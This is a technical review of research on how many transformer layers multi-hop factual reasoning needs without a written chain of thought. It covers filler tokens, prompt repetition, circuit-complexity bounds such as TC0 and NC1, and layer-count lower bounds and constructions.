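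The gains depend on the filler's position and content. Filler before the question didn't help, so a longer prompt isn't enough. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Lengthening the filler eventually stopped increasing the gain and began to reduce it. The effect also varies by model. Qwen 3 480B, the fourth model, improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

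Answers to letter questions are easier to guess than they look. For example, about 70% of the elements have English names that end in "m", so any score on the last letters of elements needs a guessing baseline. The equations are harder to guess and require longer chains. In one, ab is 51, da is 2ab − 21, and the model has to find 3da − 79. Working forwards gives 102, 81 and 243, and then the answer, 164.

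Even there, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model took four steps in that order. It could first simplify the problem to 6ab − 142, working out the 6 and the 142 without knowing ab, and then substitute 51 for ab. This shortens the chain of operations that depend on ab, because some of the work can happen in parallel.

#### Why more room could help

Brauer and colleagues found that some of this computation happens at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, the logit lens showed the first number most strongly at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

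They also tested whether the model used the information at the filler positions. They copied the filler's stored attention keys and values, through which later tokens get information from earlier ones, from the run on one question into the run on another. When the questions differed in only one of the two recalled numbers, this raised the first question's answer by 70 places in the second run's ranking of possible outputs. Copying only the 12 positions where that number was most readable produced 93% of the effect, while the other 41 positions contributed very little.

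These results suggest that depth is not the only limit. In the two-number task, the two lookups are independent, so a model can spread them across positions. Without filler, the same few positions must retrieve both numbers, keep them separate and add them.

Depth may still matter despite these results. A position doing several computations at once might finish the first lookup at layer 25, when it could have finished at layer 15 with less to do. If filler reduces that load, it leaves more layers for the next step, although the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. Comparing the first layer at which a number is readable with and without filler would test this, ideally on questions where filler turns a wrong answer into a right one.

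### Repeating the question

Repeating the question also adds positions, and unlike a row of dots, it gives the model useful text to process. In an earlier post from 2025, Greenblatt reported that repeating maths problems and adding filler each improved the immediate answers of recent models.

The benefit extends beyond maths. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They told the models not to reason and compared each prompt with a doubled version. Doubling produced a significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. At their lenient significance threshold, a treatment with no effect should produce roughly three or four of each by chance.

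Repeating the prompt lets every token in the second copy attend to the whole prompt, not just the part before it. In one task, the prompt gives a list of 50 names, followed by an instruction to name the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%.

Two-hop questions could benefit in the same way. In a second copy of "Mozart's mother's spouse", the model can start looking up Mozart's mother at the name itself, because the word "mother" has already appeared in the first copy. The first hop could then start at lower layers, leaving more layers for the second. If so, repetition should help more with this word order than with "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", where both relations come before the song title. This is a guess, because none of Leviathan and colleagues' benchmarks tests two-hop questions separately.

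Leviathan and colleagues also found that padding prompts with dots to the length of the doubled versions did not improve performance, which seems to conflict with the later findings on filler. Both studies tested DeepSeek V3, so newer models alone don't explain the difference. But the tasks differed, and Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the dots, while Brauer and colleagues first gave them five example questions that contained filler, which may have helped the models use it.

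The effect of repetition depends on the set-up. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, including HotPotQA, which contains multi-hop questions. Leviathan and colleagues point out that this study repeated only the question, while they repeated the entire prompt. When the prompt also contains a long passage, the model can reread that passage in light of the question only if the passage is repeated too.

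### From the number of steps to the layers

These scores are strong evidence that large models can chain facts without writing out the steps. On questions with few plausible shortcuts, Gemini 3 Pro immediately and correctly answered more than half of the two-hop questions and a third of the three-hop questions. Every model tested here came out by January 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the limits of newer models.

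Accuracy doesn't show where in the network the steps happen. In a 60-layer model, the two hops might take place at layers 10 and 12 or at layers 10 and 50, and those layers might vary from question to question, without changing the answer.

The number of layers also doesn't predict accuracy very well. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both have about 60 layers, but without filler, Kimi K2 was better at adding two recalled numbers and DeepSeek V3 was much better at the equations. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* finds that serial depth in models with public weights has grown only slowly in recent years. If closed models have followed the same trend, extra layers probably explain little of the difference between Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

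Brauer and colleagues' readings of the equation task give some information about layer order in a model of this size. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 appeared to resolve the whole chain at the answer position, with the earlier quantities in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the quantities spread over the dots' positions but kept the same order by depth.

This pattern is an average over 500 questions, and the logit lens is unreliable in the early layers. The pattern fits a model that solves the steps in sequence, but it doesn't show that each layer band handles the same step on every question. Researchers can't run even this check on Gemini 3 Pro or Opus 4, because it requires access to the hidden states.

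## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Mathematical proofs avoid this problem because they cover every transformer of a given design, including models whose hidden states only the developer can read. The best-known proofs treat a transformer as a circuit with a limited number of steps and identify problems that such a circuit probably can't solve. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites one of these results alongside Biran and colleagues' two-hop experiments as evidence that reasoning depends on depth. Whether the theory supports the two-hop findings depends on exactly what the theory limits.

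### Gates, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The wires never form a loop. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate takes the same time, depth determines how long the circuit takes, however many gates work in parallel.

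A single circuit can handle inputs of only one length. To study a general problem, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones, researchers use a circuit family, which has one circuit for each input length n, and examine how the circuits' size and depth grow with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, argue that this approach suits transformers because a transformer also does a lot of work in parallel over a fixed number of stages.

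Three classes of problems matter here. In all of them, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, for example as n² or n³.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | adding two numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority | constant | deciding whether the number of ones is odd |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs | grows with log n | composing permutations of five elements |

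A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and circuits of these gates can count. Suppose a gate has eight inputs, plus three extra inputs fixed at 1. It outputs 1 if at least six of the 11 inputs are 1, which happens exactly when at least three of the original eight are 1. With one such gate for each possible threshold, a circuit can compute the exact number of ones and check whether it is odd. A longer input requires more gates but no more depth.

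AC0 circuits provably can't do this, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody knows whether NC1 contains any other problems.

### Why a transformer fits into TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Here n is the number of tokens, and logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each stored value grows only in proportion to log n. For a transformer with d layers, the depth of the circuit is

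depth = 3 + (9 + 2s) · d

where s is the constant depth of a circuit that adds n numbers approximately. For 32 layers, this gives 291 + 64s, whatever the length of the prompt.

The proof relies on lookup tables. A string of 20 bits has about a million possible values, which is roughly n² for a prompt of n = 1,024 tokens. A circuit can therefore include one AND gate to detect each value. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the outputs of the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates, a circuit of depth three can compute any function of those 20 bits.

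Merrill and Sabharwal build each layer of the transformer from such tables and from additions:

1. Compute the attention score for every pair of positions (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores at each position, to normalise them (depth s).
3. Multiply each position's vector by its normalised score (depth 3).
4. Add up the results (depth s).
5. Combine the attention heads and apply the MLP (depth 3).

The additions require threshold gates, which can count like majority gates. Each layer contributes a depth of 9 + 2s, and turning tokens into vectors adds the remaining 3. A fixed number of layers therefore gives a fixed total depth.

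These circuits are far too large to build for a real model. The proof treats the whole vector at a position as a short string, but 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each make 64,000 bits, and a table with a row for every possible value would have 2^64,000 rows. The theorem depends only on the depth not growing with the prompt.

The result also depends on how the model rounds numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that earlier proofs assume a long sum is computed exactly and rounded once, whereas computers round after every addition. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. The earlier proofs rely on the order of addition not affecting the sum.

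Li and colleagues show that with step-by-step rounding and a constant number of bits per value, a transformer can compute only functions in the smaller class AC0. This implies, without any unproved assumption, that no such transformer can decide for strings of every length whether the number of ones is odd. For logarithmic precision with step-by-step rounding, they prove the TC0 bound only for numbers without an exponent.

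### Five books on a shelf

The best-known consequence of the TC0 bound concerns the composition of permutations. Given five books on a shelf and a list of n instructions for rearranging them, such as swapping the first book with the last, the problem is to decide whether the books end up in their original order.

The problem can be solved in fewer than n successive steps by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds and 1,024 take ten, whereas a person would probably carry them out one at a time. The depth grows with log n, so the problem is in NC1.

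Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also NC1-complete, so constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into a list of instructions for the five books. If TC0 circuits could solve the bookshelf problem for lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. If the classes differ, no transformer covered by the theorem can solve the problem at every length.

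Computer scientists widely believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. A claim that transformers "cannot" compose permutations without writing down steps should therefore come with the condition that the classes differ.

Small details can also affect the difficulty. With four books instead of five, constant depth is enough, because the permutations of four elements form a solvable group, and constant-depth circuits that can count can compose any number of them.

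Even if the conjecture is true, a particular transformer might handle every list that fits into its context window and fail only on longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their negative results hold only for large enough inputs.

### How written steps lift the limit

If a model writes down the order of the books after each instruction, each forward pass only has to carry out one instruction. The number of passes grows with the number of instructions, so the depth of a single pass no longer limits the whole computation.

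Li and colleagues prove more generally that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each intermediate token is the output of one gate. The position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, also contains the next gate's type and the locations of its inputs. Attention retrieves the values of those inputs, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token for later passes to use.

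The transformer can solve the bookshelf problem with a number of written steps proportional to n. With a number of steps polynomial in n, it can solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits. This proof assumes a suitable set of weights for each input length and doesn't show that training would find them.

Very short chains don't help in this sense. If the model writes only about log n tokens, a constant-depth circuit can try every possible chain in parallel and pick the one the model would have written. For example, ten tokens with two possible values each allow only 1,024 chains.

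This is consistent with ten rounds being enough for 1,024 instructions. The first round produces 512 merged instructions, all of which go on to the next round, whereas a written token can carry only one symbol. A looped transformer passes on all its vectors, so in principle it could carry out the rounds in a number of passes that grows as log n.

Li and colleagues also tested permutations of five elements in small transformers that they trained from scratch. They compared three kinds of training:

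- The model learned to give only the final answer.
- It also learned to predict the partial result at every position, but could not read these results back as input.
- It learned to write the partial results as a chain of thought.

Only the chain of thought worked well. Without it, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. The second kind of training is a control because it gives the model the same information about intermediate results as the chain does. Its failure suggests that the chain helps by letting the model use earlier results as input, rather than by teaching it more about the task.

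### When a model can do without the chain

The theorems so far concern what some transformer could do on every possible input. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a given transformer can be on average without the content of its chain of thought. They define the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. A transformer that runs a constant number of times is such a circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, written steps are unnecessary in principle.

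They prove three results under the same assumptions as the TC0 bound:

- If something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler, replaces the chain, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.
- If a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no constant-depth circuit can produce chains distributed almost exactly like the model's own.
- Once the chain is complete, one shallow computation can obtain the answer from it as accurately as the model does.

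The main example uses the 60 even permutations of five elements, which are the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. If a slightly stronger form of the conjecture holds, the best accuracy a fixed number of layers can reach on long random lists of these permutations is practically 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

Small transformers that learned to write the chain solved lists of up to 128 permutations perfectly. When the experimenters replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

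Models trained without a chain could follow a list only up to a length that depended on their depth. They tracked about 8 permutations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. If each layer applied one permutation, the limits would be 2, 4 and 8. The models must have applied several permutations per layer, even though the task has an obvious order of steps.

#### Failures below the ceiling

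A trained model can fall well short of what its fixed number of layers can compute. He and colleagues also tested a solvable group with 60 elements, for which constant-depth circuits can always find the right answer. On long lists, models without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy, because they had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest.

This is even clearer in the large models that He and colleagues tested. They described the permutations to Qwen3 models as rotations of an object and asked for its final orientation. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 62% of questions with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. When the chain was replaced with filler or removed, no model exceeded 3% for any number of rotations.

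The theory doesn't explain this result, though He and colleagues say the two agree. Four rotations is a small, fixed number, and the models failed equally on the two groups whose ceiling is 100%. A model can therefore need its chain for a task that a constant-depth circuit could do.

The same caution applies to their tests on ordinary maths problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered four reasoning models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. This shows how much those models relied on their chains, but not that the problems required them, because nobody knows how high a model could score on that benchmark without a chain.

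### Why two hops are different from n hops

The bookshelf problem is a multi-hop question whose number of hops grows with the input, whereas a two-hop question always has two. To follow one book through n instructions, one looks up where the first instruction moves it, then where the second moves it from there, and so on for n hops.

That difference takes two-hop questions outside the reach of the TC0 bound. Consider a circuit that tests whether Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of Imagine. It can have one AND gate for every person who might be the performer. The gate for John Lennon checks two things at once, whether Lennon performed Imagine and whether Ono is his spouse. The gate for Paul McCartney does the same for McCartney. An OR gate then outputs 1 if any of these gates does:

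answer is c = OR over all b of (first fact leads to b AND second fact leads from b to c)

This circuit tests every possible bridge entity in parallel, rather than first identifying Lennon and then looking up his spouse. It has no separate stage for each hop, even though the question's second hop depends on the first.

With 2,000 entities, a circuit that does this kind of parallel search needs 2,000 AND gates to test one answer to a two-hop question. For three hops it needs one for every pair of bridge entities, or 4 million, and for ten hops it needs about 5 × 10^29. The circuit's size is polynomial in the number of entities if the number of hops is fixed, but not if the number of hops grows with the input. Merging facts in pairs, as with the bookshelf instructions, keeps the circuit small but makes it deeper.

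Several formal results confirm that a fixed number of hops needs only constant depth. In *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026) point out that the questions they study, which take one to three hops through a network of facts, lie in TC0, so complexity theory does not rule out a fixed-depth transformer answering them.

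*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) studies a task in which each hop goes from a symbol in a text to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the same symbol. For any fixed number of hops, the paper expresses the task as a logical formula whose length doesn't depend on the length of the text. Any task expressed this way is in AC0, so it doesn't even require majority gates.

The theory implies even less about facts stored in a model's weights. The Imagine question is only a few tokens long, and the set of facts doesn't grow with the prompt. For example, the invented graph of Wang and colleagues allows 800,000 two-hop questions, and one large lookup table could answer all of them at constant depth. The TC0 bound doesn't exclude such a table, though it would be a poor way to store the facts.

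The TC0 bound therefore doesn't rule out a transformer answering two-hop questions, and it doesn't assign either hop to a particular layer. It can't explain why models that know both facts often fail to combine them, or why they do better when they write out the bridge entity. Relative to He and colleagues' ceiling, two-hop questions are like the four rotations that Qwen3 got wrong, because a shallow circuit could answer them but a trained model may not have learned to.

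The class is also too coarse to distinguish one real model from another, since 32 layers and 32,000 layers are both constant depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* gives figures for particular models, but its upper bound of more than 11,000 elementary steps for the largest Gemma 3 doesn't rule out two lookups either. A mathematical argument about the layers a two-hop question needs would have to count layers. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove a limit that depends on the number of layers, without relying on an unproved conjecture.

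## How many layers a chain of hops needs

Chen and colleagues' limit is one of several proven results stated directly in terms of the number of layers. In most of these proofs, the prompt lists every fact, so each fact has its own position and the network can work on many of them at once. The prompt for the Imagine question contains no facts, so the model has to retrieve them from its weights. Whether a chain of hops needs one layer per hop or far fewer depends largely on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights.

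### Why one layer can't chain two facts

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit on what a single attention layer can compute. The prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), then everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and ends with a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" The layer has to produce the answer at the word "John" in the question.

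The proof compares the layer to three people exchanging messages. Grace knows the list of mothers, Faye knows the list of professions, and Xavier knows only that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so she has to send enough for him to look up anyone's.

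With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and identifying one of them takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier will get some question wrong.

An attention layer works under the same restriction. At "John", each head adds up contributions from all the other tokens. The tokens that list the professions contribute a weighted sum of vectors with d numbers, plus one number for normalising the weights. With H heads and p bits per number, this makes H(d + 1)p bits, so the layer can't answer every question if

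H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

GPT-2 small has 12 heads of dimension 64. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12,480 bits, and the limit begins to apply at about 1,220 people. At 2,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 14%, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

A second layer removes the obstacle. The position of "John" can retrieve Helen in the first layer and her profession in the second, so it no longer needs the whole list. Peng and colleagues suspect that models with many layers have a similar weakness, but this proof covers only one layer.

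The limit on hops per layer also depends on the type of attention. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism to overcome it. *Poly-attention* (2026) proves that one layer of that mechanism would need almost n heads to chain three functions.

### One layer fewer

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to any fixed number of layers, but for a more complicated task. The model has to apply L functions in turn, and each function after the first takes two inputs, the previous result and an extra value w:

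i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1))

The second function might give a person's employer in year w₁. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use and gives the extra values only at the end.

A causal transformer, the ordinary kind whose positions can't read later ones, can solve this task with L + 1 layers and a very small width. With L layers, it fails whenever

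Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the number of tokens and d the dimension of each head. This is the closest any of these theorems comes to proving that stages are compulsory, because taking away one layer makes an easy task impossible for a small model.

However, the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so a two-layer model as wide as GPT-2 small, with an Hdp of 12,288, would need a prompt of about 10^1047 tokens for the theorem to apply. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) treats the bound as a conceptual motivation because it doesn't apply at any physically realisable prompt length.

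The result also depends on which way information can flow. An encoder, where each position can also read later ones, needs only about log L layers for the same task. At each employment record, it can use the years in the question to find the next relevant record, and it can join these connections in parallel. In a causal transformer, the records come before the years, so information about which connections will matter isn't available at the records' positions.

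### Eight hops in three rounds

When the links don't depend on a value that arrives late, a causal transformer can join them in parallel too. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, use the same symbol-following task as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last symbol is a, and the previous a is followed by b, so one hop from the end gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c.

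A transformer can provably follow k hops with about log₂ k + 2 layers. It needs only one head per layer, and its vectors don't have to get wider as the prompt gets longer. The first two layers find the one-hop link from every position. Each later layer doubles the length of all the links at once.

Suppose eight links lead from A to I, through B, C, D, E, F, G and H. In every round, each position reads the position it points to and replaces its own link with a copy of that position's link. The table shows where four of the positions point.

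| Position | Before the first round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| C | D | E | G | – |
| E | F | G | I | – |
| G | H | I | – | – |

In the first round, A's position reads B's link and then points to C, while G's position reads H's link and then points to I. The network has therefore joined the last two hops before anything connects them to A. Two more rounds complete the chain, so three rounds replace eight steps.

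This is the main counterexample to the idea that each hop needs its own stage. Each round uses the links from the round before, so the rounds still have to happen in order, but they don't correspond to hops. A's position never points to D, F, G or H. If researchers decoded every position, they would find the answer, I, at G's position in the same layer where A's position first points to C.

Doubling saves no layers on a chain of two hops, because joining two links takes one round either way. But the network finds the links from A to B and from B to C in the same layer, so only the joining has to wait for the first lookup.

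Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers with two to six layers on this task, using strings of 100 symbols and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for 16. The attention patterns closely resembled the steps of the proof, so ordinary training can find the parallel method.

The theorem rounds log₂ k down, which would give four layers for six hops. This appears to be a mistake, since four layers of the construction reach only four hops, and the trained models fit the formula better with log₂ k rounded up. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows that a fixed number of layers can handle more hops than simple doubling allows when a string's symbols are in a favourable order.

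In general, a transformer probably can't do much better than doubling. Sanford and colleagues start from a widely used conjecture that a group of computers, each with limited memory, needs a number of communication rounds that grows with log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of half the size. If this is true, a transformer that is narrow relative to k needs a depth that grows with log k. The proof assumes that k grows as a power of the prompt length, so it sets no minimum for two hops.

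Doubling also depends on the transformer's ability to process all positions at once. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, needs either k layers or a width that grows with the length of the prompt. A one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least k written tokens, unless it is very wide.

### Does each layer add only one hop?

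Petersen and colleagues nevertheless claim that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops, "even under global attention", where every position can attend to every other. They argue that through one layer, each position can get information only about its direct neighbours in the network of facts, so each further layer adds one hop.

This argument fails in the third layer. In the chain from A to I, A's position can retrieve B in the first layer and C in the second. In the third, it can read C's position instead of going back to B's. C's position already leads to E by then, so A's position has covered four hops in three layers. The argument works only if a mask prevents A's position from reading anything except its direct neighbours. The model Petersen and colleagues propose has such a mask, but ordinary transformers don't.

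Their formal proof doesn't establish linear growth either. It relies on the assumption that constant-depth circuits can't decide whether two points in a network are connected. At most, that would show the depth can't stay constant, and a depth that grows as log k would also fit. The proof also turns k-hop questions into connectivity questions, which shows that connectivity is at least as hard as following k hops. To get a lower bound for k-hop questions, the proof would have to turn connectivity questions into k-hop questions.

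*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a construction for finding paths in logarithmic depth. For every three entities i, k and j, one position checks whether the network has already found paths from i to k and from k to j. If it has, the next layer can record a path from i to j. Each round of checking and recording takes two layers. For 1,000 entities, the construction needs eight preparatory layers and ten rounds, or 28 layers in total. It also needs a billion extra positions, so it reduces depth by doing far more work in parallel.

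Petersen and colleagues concede that their bound doesn't apply to their own short questions. For these, they rely on the one-hop-per-layer argument and on experiments with three-layer models. On a set of three-hop questions about films, a transformer without the mask answered 12.9% correctly, and one with the mask answered 85.4%.

Depth can't explain this difference, because both models have three layers. The model without the mask also answered only 0.8% of the two-hop questions, for which three layers should be enough even by Petersen and colleagues' count. Another model, Graphormer, has no mask but receives information about the network's structure in a different form, and it answered 93.3% of the three-hop questions. The mask probably helps because it makes a working method easier to learn.

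### Joining facts that are stored in weights

The parallel constructions use a separate position for each link they join. The question "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" has positions only for its own words. If Jennifer's instructor is Robert, he has no position of his own, so the network can't look up his teacher at one position while it identifies him at another.

A model could still save layers by combining "teacher" and "instructor" into a single relation, "teacher of the instructor of", before using Jennifer's name. It could then apply that relation to her in one lookup, but only if it has stored a table for the combined relation.

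The 20 relations in the larger dataset of Yao, Du and colleagues make 400 ordered pairs. If each pair needs a table with an entry for each of the 500 people, the model has to store 200,000 entries, compared with 10,000 for the single relations. Four hops would need a table for each of 160,000 sequences of relations, and eight hops would need one for each of 25.6 billion.

Every entry in such a table is a memorised answer to a multi-hop question, so the tables wouldn't help with new combinations of facts.

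The network could instead calculate the combined relation. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) study automata, which move from state to state by applying a fixed rule to each input in a series. A chain of hops fits this description if the entities are the states and the relations are the inputs. They prove that a transformer can simulate T steps of any automaton with a number of layers that grows only with log T.

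In this construction, each position holds a map from every possible starting state to the next state, rather than a single state. For Jennifer's question, the position of "instructor" would hold everyone's instructor, and the position of "teacher" would hold everyone's teacher. The network could merge the two maps before identifying the person in the question, and then merge the result with other pairs, just as it joins links in the prompt.

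This method avoids a separate table for every pair of relations, but it needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to the number of states and an MLP whose width grows with the square of that number. A map of 500 people might fit into the 768 numbers of a GPT-2 small vector, but a map of a million people, songs and cities would not fit into a few thousand numbers. The method is therefore plausible for small invented worlds but not for all the facts stored in a large language model.

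Some processes need even fewer layers. Suppose someone walks along a corridor, taking one step left or right at each instruction and staying put when a wall is in the way. Two layers are enough to work out where the walker is, for any number of instructions and any length of corridor. The network first finds the last time the walker was at a wall, checking all the positions in parallel. The walker's place then depends only on how many steps went left and right since.

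Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than steps. Unlike a guess based on the song title alone, they compute the result from the whole series of instructions. In experiments, shallow transformers learned such solutions for a wide variety of automata, but the solutions generalised poorly to inputs unlike those in training, including sequences of other lengths.

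*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports similarly mixed results. In theory, six layers should be enough for sequences of 64 steps. Training produced sufficiently accurate models for more than half of the automata, but the number of layers needed didn't always match the prediction. For some automata, even the deepest models tested weren't accurate enough.

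### A lower bound for stored facts

Yao, Du and colleagues prove a lower bound for questions of the form they used in training, where the prompt names only the relations and the entity. If a causal transformer with L layers can answer all k-hop questions about a certain set of relations, then

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d the number of hidden units and H the number of heads. The theorem requires that the number of hops be at most the number of entities minus two, and that the attention weights not depend on which entity the question names. The bound holds for some set of relations, not for every set.

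The proof is again about the size of a message. Alice knows the relations and Bob knows the entity. The relations come first in the prompt, so Alice can compute everything before the entity's name without Bob's help. Bob then processes the last four tokens (the name, the question mark, the word "Answer" and the colon). At each of these tokens, every head in every layer needs a weighted sum of vectors from Alice's part of the prompt.

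Alice can calculate all these sums in advance, because the weights don't depend on Bob's entity. She sends him 4HL vectors of pd bits each, or 4LpdH bits in total. Bob could use the same message to answer the question for any entity, so the message must identify the entire combined relation.

The remaining step needs relations that combine in many different ways, and two are enough. One relation moves all the entities but one around a circle. The other sends the entity at one fixed place on the circle to the entity left out, which is a dead end, and leaves everything else where it is. We can tell when the second relation was applied from which entities reach the dead end.

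Sequences of k relations in which the second relation never occurs twice in a row all give different results, and there are at least (3/2)^k of them. Telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits. Requiring 4LpdH to be at least k/2 gives the bound.

For GPT-2 small, with p = 16, d = 768 and H = 12, the divisor is

8 × 16 × 768 × 12 = 1,179,648

For four hops, the theorem therefore requires at least 0.0000034 layers. The bound would require a second layer only for questions with more than 1.18 million hops, and would exceed the model's 12 layers only with more than 14 million. Counting only the 64 numbers that each head produces reduces the divisor to 98,304, but the bound is still far below one layer for any realistic question.

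The first condition weakens the bound further, because with 500 entities the theorem covers at most 498 hops, for which it requires 0.0004 layers. More generally, the bound never requires more than one layer for a model whose vectors have as many numbers as there are entities. It therefore doesn't conflict with the shallow solutions of Liu and colleagues, whose vectors are about that wide.

The theorem does show that a transformer of fixed size can't follow arbitrarily long chains under these conditions. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-hop questions about videos, states that for any fixed transformer, some long enough chain with a large enough set of entities is too hard to solve in one pass.

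Yao, Du and colleagues suggest that the theorem may make layer-by-layer lookup unavoidable, but the figures don't support this for the two to four hops in their experiments. They also say they don't know whether the bound holds when attention can depend on the entity. The theorem of Chen and colleagues doesn't assume that attention is independent of the entity, but it concerns the harder task with extra inputs. *Indexing* (2026) notes that nobody has proved a lower bound for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision.

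### How many layers trained models need

The experiments are more informative about short chains than the bounds are. The next table shows the fewest layers with which Yao, Du and colleagues' models exceeded 90% accuracy when trained on their smaller dataset. It also shows the number of layers that Sanford and colleagues found sufficient when the links were in the prompt.

| Hops | Facts in the weights | Links in the prompt |
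|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | not tested | 5 |
| 16 | not tested | 6 |

When the facts are stored in the weights, each extra hop takes one extra layer, as expected if the model looks up one entity after another. But the two columns differ only at four hops, by one layer. A four-layer model came fairly close to the threshold on four-hop questions with stored facts, so a different threshold or more training could remove that difference.

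Longer chains would separate the two patterns. If stored facts need one more layer for each hop, eight hops should take about nine layers, while joining relations in parallel would take about five. Researchers would need a set of invented facts small enough for a model to learn eight-hop questions. To check whether the model joins relations before it uses the entity, they could then change the entity and look for states that stay the same but still affect the answer.
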